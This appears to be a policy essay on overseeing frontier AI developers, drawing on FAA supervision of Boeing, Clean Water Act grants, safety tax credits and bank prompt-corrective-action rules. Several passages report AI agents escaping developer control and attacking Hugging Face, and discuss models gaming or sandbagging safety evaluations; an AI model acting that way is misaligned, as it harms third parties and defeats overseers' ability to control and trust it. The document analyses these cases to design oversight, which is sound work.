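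A limit on customers would affect revenue quickly. The Commerce Department imposed one in June 2026, when it let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 only to approved American organisations. Such a limit could be much harsher for an AI developer than the cap was for Boeing, because customers could leave more easily. Boeing's customers waited for their planes because they had no better alternative, while many of Anthropic's could switch to a competitor within days and might not come back.

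For the same reason, AI developers are less indispensable than Boeing, at least for now. When Fable 5 was offline for 18 days, most customers found something else to use, even if it was just one of Anthropic's older models. Governments therefore have less need to keep sanctions gentle. This could change as hospitals, banks and public agencies build their work around one company's models, and Legion's lawsuit shows that some businesses already consider themselves dependent in this way.

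The closest equivalent to the FAA's order would be a limit on new training runs or tests. The developer could keep selling its existing models but would need permission to train a larger one. After the attack on Hugging Face, for example, a regulator with this power could have limited OpenAI to tests with 50 agents at a time, and raised the limit after each series of tests that stayed contained. OpenAI had lost control of agents more than 80 times, so the regulator could have measured progress against that number. Fifty agents could still do serious damage, so the regulator would first have had to check that the test environment was isolated.

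The comparison fails because a dangerous ability in an AI model is a different kind of fault from the missing bolts. The bolts were a production fault that affected some aircraft, and slower production gives workers more time to get each aircraft right. MCAS was part of the design, so every 737 MAX had it. Building fewer aircraft would not have made those already flying any safer. Instead, the FAA grounded all of them for 20 months, which Boeing expected in early 2020 to cost it more than $18 billion. Copies of an AI model are identical, so a dangerous ability is much more like MCAS, and the remedy is to withdraw the model.

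The FAA had also already approved the aircraft's design as safe, so airlines could check the door panel's bolts against it. AI regulators have no approved design to compare a model with, so their inspectors would have to judge the developer's methods, for instance by reading the logs of agent tests and questioning engineers. That takes more expertise than looking for missing bolts, and probably more people. The FAA used about 35 staff for one audit of two factories, almost as many as the 38 who work on AI safety across all developers at the EU's AI Office.

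A regulator that short of staff will have to delegate some tests to developers, and it could check their work by adapting the FAA's system of alternating weeks. Alternating between whole models would take too long, because a frontier developer releases only a handful of models, while Boeing delivers hundreds of aircraft a year. The regulator could instead repeat a random sample of the developer's tests on each model, without saying in advance which ones, and take back the testing if its own results were consistently worse than the developer's.

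## Paying for safety: grants, tax credits and government testing

A government can pay for the staff a regulator needs to repeat a developer's safety tests, or for the extra tests a developer is required to run. Britain does both. It leads a £27 million fund for research on keeping AI under human control, and in October 2026 it promised another £120 million to the institute that tests frontier models before release. The best evidence on what such funding achieves comes from a much older programme, in which the United States ordered its cities to clean up their sewage and paid most of the cost.

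### When a subsidy changes the decision

What a developer gains by breaking a safety rule is mostly the money it saves by not complying. Call the cost of compliance C, and let b be what the developer itself gains by complying, for instance because customers trust it more. If the government pays a subsidy s only to developers that comply, a developer that cares about expected money will comply when

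b + p × F + s > C,

where p × F is the expected penalty, as before.

Suppose compliance costs a developer $100 million and brings it $20 million in benefits, while the expected penalty for breaking the rule is $40 million. Complying then leaves the developer $40 million worse off than breaking the rule, so a subsidy must exceed $40 million to make it comply. If the government doubles the expected penalty to $80 million, the two options cost the developer the same, and any subsidy or further increase in the penalty makes complying cheaper.

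The penalty is usually the better choice because it costs taxpayers little and leaves the cost with the company that creates the risk. But it works only if the company can pay. The start-up in the first section, for example, could expect to lose at most $20 million, however large the fine. If its other figures are the same, it needs a subsidy of more than $60 million.

Subsidies also go to developers that would have complied anyway. Suppose ten developers face the same cost and the same expected penalty of $40 million. Six gain $70 million from complying, so they would comply without a subsidy, while the other four gain only $20 million. Giving all ten a subsidy of $41 million costs $410 million, but only four of them comply because of it, at more than $100 million each. Paying the full cost of compliance for those four alone would be cheaper. Economists call the share of subsidised work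 that would not have happened without the money its additionality, and here it is 40 per cent.

All this assumes that the government can tell who has complied. Suppose instead that it pays every developer that claims to comply and catches one false claim in ten, in which case it takes back the subsidy and imposes a $400 million fine. A developer that cheats keeps the subsidy nine times out of ten, so complying gains it, on average, only a tenth of the subsidy. To make compliance worthwhile, the subsidy would have to exceed $400 million instead of $40 million. A government that pays for safety therefore still has to inspect developers.

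A subsidy of this kind cannot work, however large, if nobody knows how to meet the standard. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) examine what a developer would have to write in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In the simplest version, the developer argues that the model cannot cause a catastrophe. For more dangerous models, the developer has to show that its safeguards work or that the model will not use its abilities to do harm, and Buhl and colleagues concede that nobody yet knows how to show this reliably. Claude Mythos 5 exploits software flaws so well that the simplest argument has probably already failed for hacking. Where there is no reliable method, the government has to pay researchers to find one before it can sensibly reward developers for using it or punish them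 for not using it.

### What the sewage grants achieved

When Congress rewrote the Clean Water Act in 1972, more than a quarter of American sewage plants used only primary treatment, which filters out large debris but leaves most organic waste. The Act gave every plant until 1977 to adopt secondary treatment, which removes about 85 per cent of that waste. The upgrade cost up to 30 per cent of the original price of the plant. Flynn (2022), in *Essays on Intergovernmental Grant Programs*, describes how the law combined a requirement with funding. A city that broke the terms of its permit risked a fine of up to $25,000 a day, but the federal government paid 75 per cent of the cost of approved projects, a share that fell to 55 per cent from 1981.

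Congress divided the money among the states by a formula based mainly on population and estimated need, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Allocation of Wastewater Treatment* (2014). The states then ranked projects by factors such as how bad the nearby water pollution was and how many people it affected. The grants totaled $153 billion in 2014 dollars between 1972 and 1988.

In *Consequences of the Clean Water Act and the Demand for Water Quality* (2017, final version 2019), Keiser and Shapiro used 50 million pollution readings to measure what grants to wastewater treatment plants achieved. They compared the water before and after each grant, upstream and downstream of the plant, and between plants that received grants early and late. Because a plant cannot pollute the water upstream of it, changes there suggest how the river would have changed without the grant.

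The grants made rivers cleaner. Each one reduced the chance that water downstream was unfit for fishing by about half a percentage point, and the effect lasted around 30 years. Nationally, the share of waters safe for fishing rose by 12 percentage points between 1972 and 2001. The grants caused only part of that rise, and Keiser and Shapiro noted in an early draft that pollution had been falling even faster before 1972. A government that cited the national trend as proof of success would have overstated what the grants achieved.

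Making one mile of river fit for fishing cost about $1.5 million a year. In the early draft, the average project cost around $35 million and raised the value of homes within 25 miles by about $9 million, or a quarter of the cost. House prices don't reflect some benefits, including those to people who live further away or don't know that the water has improved. In an Iowa State University summary of later work, Keiser lists human health as a large benefit that most studies barely count. Flynn and Marcus found that the grants raised average birth weight by 8 grams. For the programme to have been worth its cost, though, the benefits that house prices don't reflect would have to be at least three times as large as those they do, which is possible but has not been shown.

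The benefits of subsidising AI safety will be harder to measure than waste in a river or the value of a house, because nobody can test for a catastrophe that did not happen or look up its market price.

### Whether cities spent the money on sewage

Keiser and Shapiro estimate that each dollar of grant money for sewage works raised a city's spending on them by about a dollar. This suggests that cities cut little of their own planned sewage spending to use the money elsewhere.

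Flynn disputes this result. Using records from 112 cities, he estimates that spending rose by only 45 cents for each dollar, and that the figure depended heavily on each city's position under the mandate.

| City's position | Extra sewage spending per grant dollar |
|---|---|
| Grant roughly equal to the cost of the required upgrade | About $1.00 |
| Grant larger than the cost of the required upgrade | $0.27 |
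| Plant already met the standard | $0.03 |
| All 112 cities | $0.45 |

Two cities on Oregon's Willamette River illustrate the difference. The state had made Eugene adopt secondary sewage treatment in 1960 because its waste flowed downstream to other towns. Portland, at the bottom of the river, was under no such order and still had to upgrade in 1972. Its grant paid for work that federal law now required. Eugene already met the standard but also received money to expand its plant and improve a pumping station. On average, cities in Eugene's position used the grants to lower residents' water bills.

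Flynn argues that the earlier estimate was too high because it compared cities that received large grants with cities that received small ones. That comparison works only if all cities respond to a dollar in the same way, and they did not. His explanation is persuasive, although his sample includes only cities with more than 75,000 people and covers about a sixth of the grant money. He also calculates that each dollar the cities actually spent on sewage works returned about $1.01 in measured benefits. If so, the treatment plants roughly broke even, and much of the programme's poor record came from money that never reached them.

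The lesson for AI is that governments should pay developers only for work that the law requires and that they have not yet done, and should pay no more than the work costs. If a government gave $100 million to developers that already met a safety standard, and they behaved like the compliant cities, safety spending would rise by $3 million. The developers would probably spend the rest on chips, whereas the cities used it to lower bills.

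To follow that advice, governments would need information about AI that they do not have. The Environmental Protection Agency had engineers' estimates of the cost of an upgrade for a given flow of sewage, yet many grants were still far too large. Nobody has a comparable estimate of the cost of isolating 1,000 hacking agents.

Congress later shifted federal support from grants to state funds that lend money for wastewater projects and relend the repayments. By 2023 state and local governments accounted for 92 per cent of public spending on wastewater infrastructure, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Wastewater Infrastructure Funding*. Loans might suit a young AI company that cannot afford auditors yet but expects revenue in two years. Having to repay the money would also discourage companies from asking for funds they do not need.

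### Britain's Alignment Project

The UK's AI Security Institute, part of the science and technology department, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with over £15 million. Alignment research aims to make AI systems do what people intend and stay under human control. OpenAI blamed a failure of alignment for the attack on Hugging Face. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The other funders include the Canadian and Australian AI safety institutes, several charities, and Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI.

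The first 60 projects vary widely. LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them, in language that people can read. Economists at Yale and MIT are studying how to design rules and incentives for AI systems, including what a system should remember and forget. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are working on a training method whose results would be easier to predict. The institute made these awards in February 2026, so the researchers have had little time to produce results.

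More than 800 applicants sought grants from the AI Security Institute, and fewer than one in thirteen received one. The average award was about £450,000, so the institute could have funded the other 41 proposals on its shortlist for roughly £18 million, though its reviewers may have had good reasons to reject them. In February the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* promised a second round. The institute's *The Alignment Project* now says that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, although the institute expects to offer other academic grants. Researchers deciding whether to build a career in this field would want steadier funding.

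Two smaller British programmes fund related research. The AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI Resilience* lists 20 projects, with up to £200,000 each, on protecting financial markets, hospitals and other systems that use AI. The institute's Challenge Fund offers similar sums for research on AI misuse and security. According to the institute's *Grants*, it normally pays Challenge Fund recipients monthly, after they report on agreed milestones, and applicants should propose research "that would not otherwise occur without this funding". This additionality test is easier to apply to a university team with no other source of money than to a company with billions.

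These sums are very small compared with what developers earn and spend. At the exchange rate of OpenAI's donation, the £27 million fund is worth about $36 million, or OpenAI's revenue for about eight hours. Anthropic's draft bill sets a threshold of $1 billion a year in research spending, which is 28 times the whole fund.

Developers could do far more themselves. *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026) recounts that OpenAI promised its safety team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured, but gave it only 1 to 2 per cent. Its donation to the Alignment Project was $7.5 million, or less than two hours of revenue. OpenAI says the money does not influence which projects the institute selects, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. That may be true, but a government that wants independent research on the safety of OpenAI's models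 would do better to fund it without OpenAI's money.

The main argument for publicly funding safety research is that the results can help every developer. A company that pays for a new safety method bears the whole cost, but its competitors can copy the method once it is published, so companies will fund too little of this work even if they care about safety. A method that cut the cost of compliance from $100 million to $50 million would also lead the developer in the example above to comply without a subsidy or a change in the fine.

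### Testing as a public service

Besides paying other people to do research, a government can test models itself. The UK's AI Security Institute tests the most powerful models before developers release them. It has recruited over 100 technical staff, while the EU's AI Office has 38 people working on AI safety. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does similar work. Both governments tested Claude Fable 5's safeguards before its release.

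Free government testing lowers a developer's compliance costs and can make breaches more likely to be detected. Suppose compliance costs $100 million, of which testing makes up $30 million. If the government pays for the testing, the developer's cost falls to $70 million and the subsidy it needs falls from over $40 million to over $10 million. If the tests also make breaches a quarter more likely to be detected, the expected penalty rises from $40 million to $50 million, which closes the remaining gap.

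A public tester can also study questions that developers have little reason to ask. The AI Security Institute compared the hacking abilities of open-weight models, which anyone can download, with those of closed models, which companies keep on their own servers. It found that recent open models performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. A government can use this gap to estimate roughly how much time it gains by keeping a dangerous model off the market. If it takes a closed model offline and a comparable open one appears six months later, it has those six months to repair the software that such models can attack.

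No British or American law obliges a developer to let these institutes test its models. In Britain, a developer that refuses loses the institute's help and perhaps some public trust, but it can still release the model. The consequences are less clear in the United States, where a developer thinking of refusing CAISI would have to consider what the Commerce Department did to Anthropic in June. Only the EU can fine a developer for refusing access. The bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal would go further and keep untested models off the market.

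When testing is voluntary, the developers with the most to hide have the most reason to refuse. Even a willing developer decides when testers get the model and how long they have with it. A sensible law would make access compulsory and keep testing free for developers. They could then not object to the cost, and the regulator would not depend on their goodwill.

Britain has so far expanded the service without making it compulsory. In October 2026, ahead of the annual budget, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced a package of AI measures. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* connects the £120 million for the institute with the security incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026), the budget also included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to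 investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue agents. Governments now learn about such incidents mainly from the companies responsible, so the unit may be as valuable as the extra tests.

Another £165 million will go to a programme on biological threats. *Budget Bytes* (2026), from the British technology trade association techUK, says the programme will also receive up to £200 million in model credits and access from OpenAI and Anthropic. That could exceed the government's own contribution, although the credits probably cost the companies much less than their face value. The gift makes the work possible sooner, but leaves a public safety programme dependent on two of the companies it may have to criticise. Boeing's history is a warning, because Boeing paid the people who checked its aircraft for the FAA.

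Winter and Bullock (2026) argue in *Radical Optionality* that governments should spend far more. They say that nobody can yet predict which rules advanced AI will need, and that hiring experts, setting up secure testing and drafting flexible powers takes years. They therefore want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now and spend almost without limit on the ability to regulate well later. They think a measure with a 95 per cent chance of being useless is still worth its cost if it has a 5 per cent chance of helping with a technology this important.

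The point about lead times is right, as the AI Office's shortage of experts shows. But the argument about cost cannot help a government choose between projects, because advocates of almost any project could claim it has a 5 per cent chance of helping. It also assumes that money is the scarce resource, when people who can evaluate a frontier model are much scarcer. Doubling a testing budget does not double their number, though it does let a government pay them better.

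### Tax credits for safety research

Arbel, a law professor at the University of Alabama, wants the US government to reward developers for safety instead of only threatening them, an approach he calls catalytic regulation. American politicians fear falling behind China and resist new duties on AI companies, so he argues that a tax credit, which imposes no duty and doesn't slow companies down, would be easier to pass. He also thinks incentives would produce the knowledge needed to write later rules.

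Arbel's first proposal is a tax credit for safety research, modelled on the Orphan Drug Act of 1983. The Act gave drug companies a tax credit for testing treatments for rare diseases, which they had neglected because few patients would buy them. Hundreds of such drugs have since won approval. The credit changed where companies spent money they already had. Arbel expects a similar effect at AI developers when research directors decide which team gets the next engineers or chips.

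Subsidies for orphan drugs are an imperfect guide to subsidies for AI safety research. A regulator has to approve an orphan drug for a particular disease, so the government can see what it has paid for, but AI safety research has no such test. The number of approvals also doesn't show how many of the drugs companies would have developed without the subsidy.

The first problem for a safety credit is additionality, or whether it leads to work that developers would not have done anyway. Suppose a developer already spends $200 million a year on safety, and a 25 per cent credit leads it to spend $220 million. If the credit covers all safety spending, the government pays $55 million for extra work it could have bought directly for $20 million.

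The usual remedy is to pay only for increases over past spending, which would cut the government's bill to $5 million. But this rewards companies that neglected safety in the past. If a careless competitor raises its safety spending from $20 million to $220 million, it collects $50 million, ten times as much as the careful developer, though both end up spending the same amount. A company that expects such a credit also has a reason to postpone its safety work until the law takes effect.

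A third design would subsidise safety spending above a fixed share of a company's research budget, say 5 per cent. A careless developer would receive nothing until it reached that level, and a careful one would not be penalised for starting early. Some money would still go to work that careful developers would have done anyway. No design avoids both problems completely, but this one at least does not reward developers for having neglected safety in the past.

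Relabelling could waste even more money. Suppose a developer with a research budget of $5 billion reclassifies $200 million of its ordinary engineering as safety work. With a 25 per cent tax credit, it would collect $50 million for work it was already doing.

Arbel acknowledges that safety research is hard to distinguish from other AI research, and says that a companion paper sets out audits to deal with this. He also argues that developers already spend as much as they want on making models more capable, so it would be irrational for them to set up elaborate schemes to divert modest safety subsidies to that purpose. This argument doesn't address relabeling. A company that relabels its existing work as safety research could receive $50 million for some paperwork, without diverting any money. It would risk its reputation only if outsiders could tell that the label was wrong.

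Often they could not, because the same work can make a model both safer and more capable. Training a model to follow instructions makes it less likely to do something harmful and also easier to sell. Arbel himself notes that scores on safety tests tend to rise with general ability. The Alignment Project faces the same problem. The training method from Stanford may make models more predictable, but the team will also test whether a change to the model's design speeds up training and improves performance. If it does, a public safety grant will have helped developers build more powerful models faster.

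The subsidy condition suggests a way to limit the damage. Work that improves the product has a large private benefit b, so developers will do much of it without help. A credit should therefore cover work that does little for sales, such as protecting model weights from theft, isolating test environments, giving outside evaluators access and investigating incidents. Such work is easier to audit than research claims and less likely to make models more capable. The credit would, however, exclude some research that improves both safety and performance, including some that might matter a great deal. Grants are a better way to pay for that research, since experts can judge each proposal.

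A tax credit also does little for a company that owes no tax. Young AI companies often make losses, and these companies may be unable to afford compliance. The government could pay them the credit in cash, as some countries do for ordinary research, but then it has to check their claims even more carefully.

### Customers, contracts and prizes

Arbel also proposes a credit for customers. A business that bought AI services with a safety certificate might get 10 per cent of the price back. Foreign developers would also have to earn the certificate to compete for American customers on equal terms, much as foreign manufacturers redesigned their appliances to qualify for American energy-efficiency credits.

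This measure would be expensive, although he describes his measures as low-cost. If all of OpenAI's customers qualified, 10 per cent of its revenue would come to $4 billion a year, more than 100 times the Alignment Project's total. Once every major developer had a certificate, none would have an advantage over the others, and the government would be paying people to use more AI. The certificate would also have to cover properties such as resistance to deceptive behaviour, which, unlike a refrigerator's use of electricity, nobody can yet measure reliably.

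Preference in government contracts is more promising because the government will buy AI services anyway. Arbel would give developers with a good safety record priority for federal contracts, faster security clearances and access to government data for safety research. This incentive weakens as more developers compete. Suppose compliance would leave each of three equally placed developers $40 million worse off, and only those that comply can bid for a contract worth $90 million in profit. If two comply, each can expect $45 million, which is enough. If all three do, each can expect only $30 million, so the third developer stays out. All three would comply only if the contract were worth more than $120 million, or if the government split its purchases among everyone who qualified.

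Officials can also use contracts for purposes other than safety. In the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the government used its buying power against the company for keeping restrictions on its models. A government that favored safe developers in its contracts would need published criteria and an independent body to apply them. Otherwise, a company might gain more by pleasing officials than by making its models safer.

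Prestige is the cheapest of these incentives. Arbel suggests a presidential medal for safety research and a public ranking of developers, and cites two American precedents. One is the Baldrige award, which honours well-run organisations and carries no cash prize. An analysis estimated its benefits at roughly 820 times its costs. The other is a voluntary safety programme run by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, whose member workplaces have injury rates about 50 per cent below their industry averages.

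Neither figure proves much, since the National Institute of Standards and Technology runs the Baldrige award and commissioned the analysis of it, and workplaces have to show a good safety record to join the other programme, so their low injury rates partly reflect who gets in. Arbel thinks prestige is hard to fake, but a public ranking would give developers a reason to train models to do well on whatever it measured. A medal for a published method that other companies have adopted would be harder to win that way.

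His broader argument is stronger than these examples. He presents incentives as a complement to regulation and points out that safety practices that become common can define "reasonable care" in a negligence case. If subsidies led several developers to adopt and publish a good method of isolating hacking agents, a court could compare OpenAI's test environment with theirs.

Until such rules exist, however, the sewage grants suggest that subsidies alone will have modest results. A developer that isn't legally required to do the work is more like Eugene than Portland, because it can accept the money and spend no more on safety than it had already planned.

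## Failing banks: fixed steps that end in government takeover

An official who finds an AI developer breaking a safety rule can usually choose whether to act. American bank regulators have less choice. Under the prompt corrective action rules, which Congress passed in 1991, they must take increasingly severe steps as a bank's finances get worse, and the last step is to take the bank away from its owners. NPR's *Federal regulators close Indiana's United Fidelity in biggest U.S. bank closure* (2026) describes the takeover, on 27 November 2026, of a bank with almost $6 billion in assets.

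### Five categories of bank

The rules depend on a bank's capital, which is roughly the value of its assets minus what it owes. Capital absorbs losses before depositors suffer any. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a government agency, generally insures each depositor for up to $250,000 at each bank, so its insurance fund can lose money once the capital runs out.

Regulators sort banks into five categories by several capital ratios. The leverage ratio divides capital by total assets, while risk-based ratios give risky loans more weight than safe assets such as government bonds. A bank drops to a lower category if it falls short on any one ratio. The table shows two of the ratios, from eCFR's *Capital measures and capital category definitions*, and the main consequences under the U.S. Code.

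| Category | Leverage ratio | Total risk-based ratio | Main consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | 5% or more | 10% or more | No dividend that would make the bank undercapitalized |
| Adequately capitalized | 4% or more | 8% or more | The same |
| Undercapitalized | Below 4% | Below 8% | A plan to restore capital, generally within 45 days, and limits on growth, acquisitions and new branches |
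| Significantly undercapitalized | Below 3% | Below 6% | At least one severe measure, such as a forced share sale, a merger or new managers, and no bonuses for senior executives without approval |
| Critically undercapitalized | Tangible equity of 2% of assets or less | Not used | A receiver or conservator within 90 days, with narrow exceptions |

Suppose a bank has $100 million in assets and $5 million in capital. If its loans lose $1.1 million in value, its leverage ratio falls to 3.9 per cent and it becomes undercapitalized. A loss of $2.1 million makes it significantly undercapitalized, and a loss of $3.1 million makes it critically undercapitalized, although it still owns slightly more than it owes. Congress wanted regulators to step in at that point, while some capital was left to protect the deposit insurance fund.

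If a bank fails to submit an acceptable plan or to carry it out, the regulator must treat it as significantly undercapitalized, so the bank cannot gain time by stalling. Any company that controls the bank must guarantee the plan, up to 5 per cent of the bank's assets.

At the last step, the regulator can do something other than appoint a receiver only if the FDIC agrees and the regulator explains in writing why the alternative is better. That decision lapses after 90 days unless the regulator renews it. If the bank is still critically undercapitalized about nine months later, the regulator must appoint a receiver unless the bank passes several tests of recovery and the heads of the regulator and the FDIC both certify that they do not expect it to fail.

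### Why Congress made the steps compulsory

*Bank Supervision* (1991), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, studied 72 banks that had struggled to meet capital standards. It found that regulators had wide discretion and preferred to work informally with banks. In about half of the cases, the banks' capital did not improve or the underlying causes remained. GAO judged that regulators could and should have taken stronger action in 37 cases, and found that banks were more likely to improve when regulators used their strongest powers. This comparison is not conclusive, because regulators chose which banks to treat harshly. By then, bank failures had brought the deposit insurance fund close to insolvency.

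Regulators are tempted to delay closing a failing bank because closure causes trouble at once, while the bank might recover if they wait. Delay is also dangerous, for the reason Shavell gave. The owners of a bank with $1 million of capital left can make a bet that either gains or loses $20 million. They keep the gain if they win, but other people bear $19 million of the loss if they lose. Limiting a weak bank's growth and the interest it may offer depositors makes such bets harder to finance.

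GAO had proposed automatic "tripwires" tied to specific unsafe practices. Congress instead tied the compulsory steps to a bank's capital and left regulators more discretion over bad management and risky lending. Capital is easier to define in a statute, but it usually falls only after bad management has caused losses.

### A takeover in one weekend

United Fidelity Bank, of Evansville, Indiana, had been under an order to improve its lending and risk management since October 2023, according to Freedom Bunker's *FDIC Shutters $6BN Indiana Lender In Biggest Bank Failure In Two Years* (2026). In June 2026 it reported $16.7 million of seriously troubled loans. Three months later it reported $2.16 billion, about 70 per cent of its loan book, nearly all of it secured by apartment buildings.

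On 29 September the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), its federal regulator, stated that the bank was critically undercapitalized. The OCC capped the bank's deposits, barred it from making new commercial loans without permission, banned executive bonuses and gave the board five days to produce a rescue plan. The OCC closed the bank 59 days later and appointed the FDIC as receiver.

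The directors lost control at that moment, but customers noticed little. In a statement quoted in Mint's *US regulators shut Indiana-based United Fidelity Bank, marking biggest failure* (2026), the FDIC told depositors that they could use their cards and write cheques over the weekend, and borrowers that they should keep paying. First Citizens, a North Carolina bank that had won a competitive auction for the business, took over almost all the deposits and assets and reopened the branches on Saturday or Monday. The public had no advance notice because a warning might have started a run on the bank.

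Shareholders are paid last from whatever the receiver recovers and usually lose everything. Depositors with more than $250,000 can also lose money if no buyer takes on their deposits. The FDIC expects the failure to cost its fund $1.83 billion, about 31 per cent of the bank's assets. Insured banks pay for the fund through premiums, so careful banks help pay for the failures of careless ones. A guarantee from the bank's parent companies would have covered at most about $295 million, or 5 per cent of the bank's $5.9 billion in assets, which is less than a sixth of the expected loss.

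The FDIC tries to reduce such losses by attracting more bidders. ABA Banking Journal's *FDIC's Hill* (2025) reports that the agency decided to let private equity firms and other nonbanks bid for failed banks.

### How the rules performed in a crisis

The financial crisis that began in 2007 was the first real test of this process. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) followed the 569 banks that fell into one of the three lowest capital categories between January 2006 and September 2010. Of these, 270 failed, 223 were still in trouble at the end, 46 dissolved at little or no cost to the deposit insurance fund, and only 30 recovered. Another 25 banks failed without entering the process.

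All 270 failures cost the fund money, with a median loss of 27.7 per cent of the bank's assets. The median for the 25 banks that skipped the process was 29.1 per cent. After allowing for the banks' condition, GAO estimated that the process reduced losses by 1 to 3 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance.

This comparison probably understates the benefit. Banks hold extra capital to stay clear of the thresholds, which may prevent failures, and prevented failures don't appear in studies of failed banks. FDIC officials also told GAO that the 90-day deadline gave buyers time to inspect a bank and led to higher bids. Regulators valued the rules as a defence against political pressure to leave a failing bank open.

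The main weakness was that reported capital fell too late. A bank can report a doubtful loan at close to its full value until it admits that the borrower will not pay. Of the 270 banks, 40 per cent were already significantly or critically undercapitalized when the process began. United Fidelity's accounts for September 2026 show the same problem, putting its equity at about 6.6 per cent of assets, far above the 2 per cent threshold. The OCC had presumably counted losses the bank had not yet recorded.

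Regulators had often identified banks as at risk well before they failed. Of 252 failed banks, 82.5 per cent had been on a watch list within two years of failure, and the median time from listing to failure was 631 days. Yet in a group of 60 banks that failed between January 2008 and June 2009, half received no enforcement action until their last 180 days. Regulators waited when action was optional, much as they had in the 1980s.

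GAO found better early signals. By the end of 2007, troubled loans made up 3.2 per cent of assets at banks that later failed, compared with 1 per cent at comparable banks. A model combining several such signals put the average chance of failing within a year at 20 per cent for banks that failed without entering the process, and at 3 per cent for healthy banks. If such estimates are right, four in five banks with a 20 per cent risk will survive the year, so an automatic takeover at that level would mostly affect banks that did not need it. Automatically requiring a repair plan might be worthwhile despite the false alarms.

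GAO recommended that regulators consider additional triggers. Fifteen years later, the compulsory steps still depend on capital. A regulator may treat a bank with other serious faults as one category lower, but cannot use this power to place a bank in the bottom category.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian lender to technology companies, met its capital requirements until days before it failed in March 2023. It had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost market value as interest rates rose. Accounting rules let a bank value bonds at roughly their purchase price if it intends to hold them to maturity, so most of these losses did not reduce its reported capital ratios. Most of its deposits were above the insurance limit. When depositors learned that the bank had sold bonds at a loss and needed new capital, they tried to withdraw $42 billion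 in one day. Regulators closed the bank the next morning, before the 90-day clock had started.

Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings when it failed, three times the average for similar banks, according to Reg Report's *Bank's board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023). None of these warnings triggered a compulsory step. In its review, the Federal Reserve (2023) blamed the bank's managers and directors but admitted that its supervisors had failed to act forcefully enough.

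In August 2026 two other regulators, the OCC and the FDIC, gave such warnings less force by issuing a rule that concentrates supervision on material financial risks. Examiners can still offer observations about a bank's policies and procedures, but the bank no longer has to respond to them (Morgan Lewis, 2026). The agencies can still order banks to correct violations. The rule may save banks some pointless paperwork, but it also makes the capital ratios more important.

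A bank can falsify those ratios too. The OCC closed the First National Bank of Lindsay, in Oklahoma, after finding deceptive records that had hidden that the bank had lost its capital, according to the OCC's *US Office Of The Comptroller Of The Currency Appoints Receiver*.

### What could trigger the steps at an AI developer

Capital is an imperfect measure, but it is close to what the government wants to protect, because a bank without capital cannot absorb another loss. AI developers have no equivalent measure. OpenAI had huge revenue when its agents attacked Hugging Face, so its finances did not show how safe it was.

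A regulator could act on failed evaluations, which can come before any harm. But a developer can train a model on questions like those in the test, or submit a weaker version than the one its own staff use. Bengio and colleagues warned that a model may also pass and show the dangerous ability later. Even a model that can hack well may be well guarded by its developer, so a failed test of abilities should lead to a demand for stronger safeguards before anyone considers a takeover.

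Incident counts are more like capital, since both change after something has gone wrong. They also depend on how hard the developer looks. OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face attack from the victim, and a company with worse monitoring might have reported fewer than 80 losses of control. Dividing incidents by the number of tests would be fairer to developers that test a lot, but a company could then improve its rate by running thousands of easy tests. A count of serious incidents that outsiders discovered before the developer did would be harder to manipulate, and it would penalise poor monitoring instead of honest reporting.

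Security audits can reveal a weakness before a thief uses it. But their findings go out of date whenever the developer changes its systems, and a developer that knows when an audit is coming can prepare for it, as Boeing could before its routine inspections. Unannounced break-in attempts by government testers would be a better measure of security, though even these would come too late if someone had already copied the weights.

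Combining measures helps, but the results depend on how many flags the regulator requires. Suppose one of ten developers is unsafe, and each of three independent measures has a 60 per cent chance of flagging it and a 10 per cent chance of wrongly flagging any safe developer. If one flag is enough, the regulator catches the unsafe developer 94 per cent of the time but also flags an average of about 2.4 safe ones. Requiring two flags reduces these false alarms to about one in every four rounds of checks, but also lowers the chance of catching the unsafe developer to 65 per cent.

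One flag could therefore trigger a mild automatic step, such as a repair plan and a ban on larger training runs until the regulator accepts it. Two flags could force the regulator either to appoint a receiver or to get a second agency's agreement not to and publish its reasons. This would borrow the most useful part of the banking rules, which requires regulators to sign off on a decision not to act. The deadline would have to be much shorter than 90 days, since the attack on Hugging Face lasted two and a half days, and the regulator would need a stop order in the meantime.

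### What a receiver would need

The FDIC has run receiverships for decades but was still unprepared in 2023. Its inspector general found that it lacked the staff and technology to handle the failure of large regional banks and had not trained or rehearsed enough (*FDIC not ready to handle regional bank failures*, ABA Banking Journal, 2024). A new agency taking over its first AI developer would probably do worse.

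The receiver would need control of the model weights, the data centres and the accounts with cloud providers, and a list of every model copy and every running agent. The company's own records might not be enough if agents had got into its internal systems, as California alleges happened at OpenAI. The receiver would also need engineers who understood those systems. AI researchers could join a competitor within days, whereas a bank's cashiers have little reason to resign when a new owner arrives.

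Switching off every model at once could harm hospitals or businesses that rely on them. If the receiver kept a safe older model available, it would have to pay for computing from the first day. The FDIC needed a lot of cash quickly when banks failed in 2023, and it has since arranged a faster way to borrow against a failed bank's assets. Even if the receiver took every model offline, it would have to keep the security team working, because a thief might try to steal the weights during the confusion.

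Selling an AI company would be harder than selling a bank. First Citizens could run United Fidelity's branches much as it ran its own, but a competitor that bought a dangerous model would take on the same danger. The receiver could sell the chips and the safer models, and either keep the dangerous model's weights under guard or delete them.

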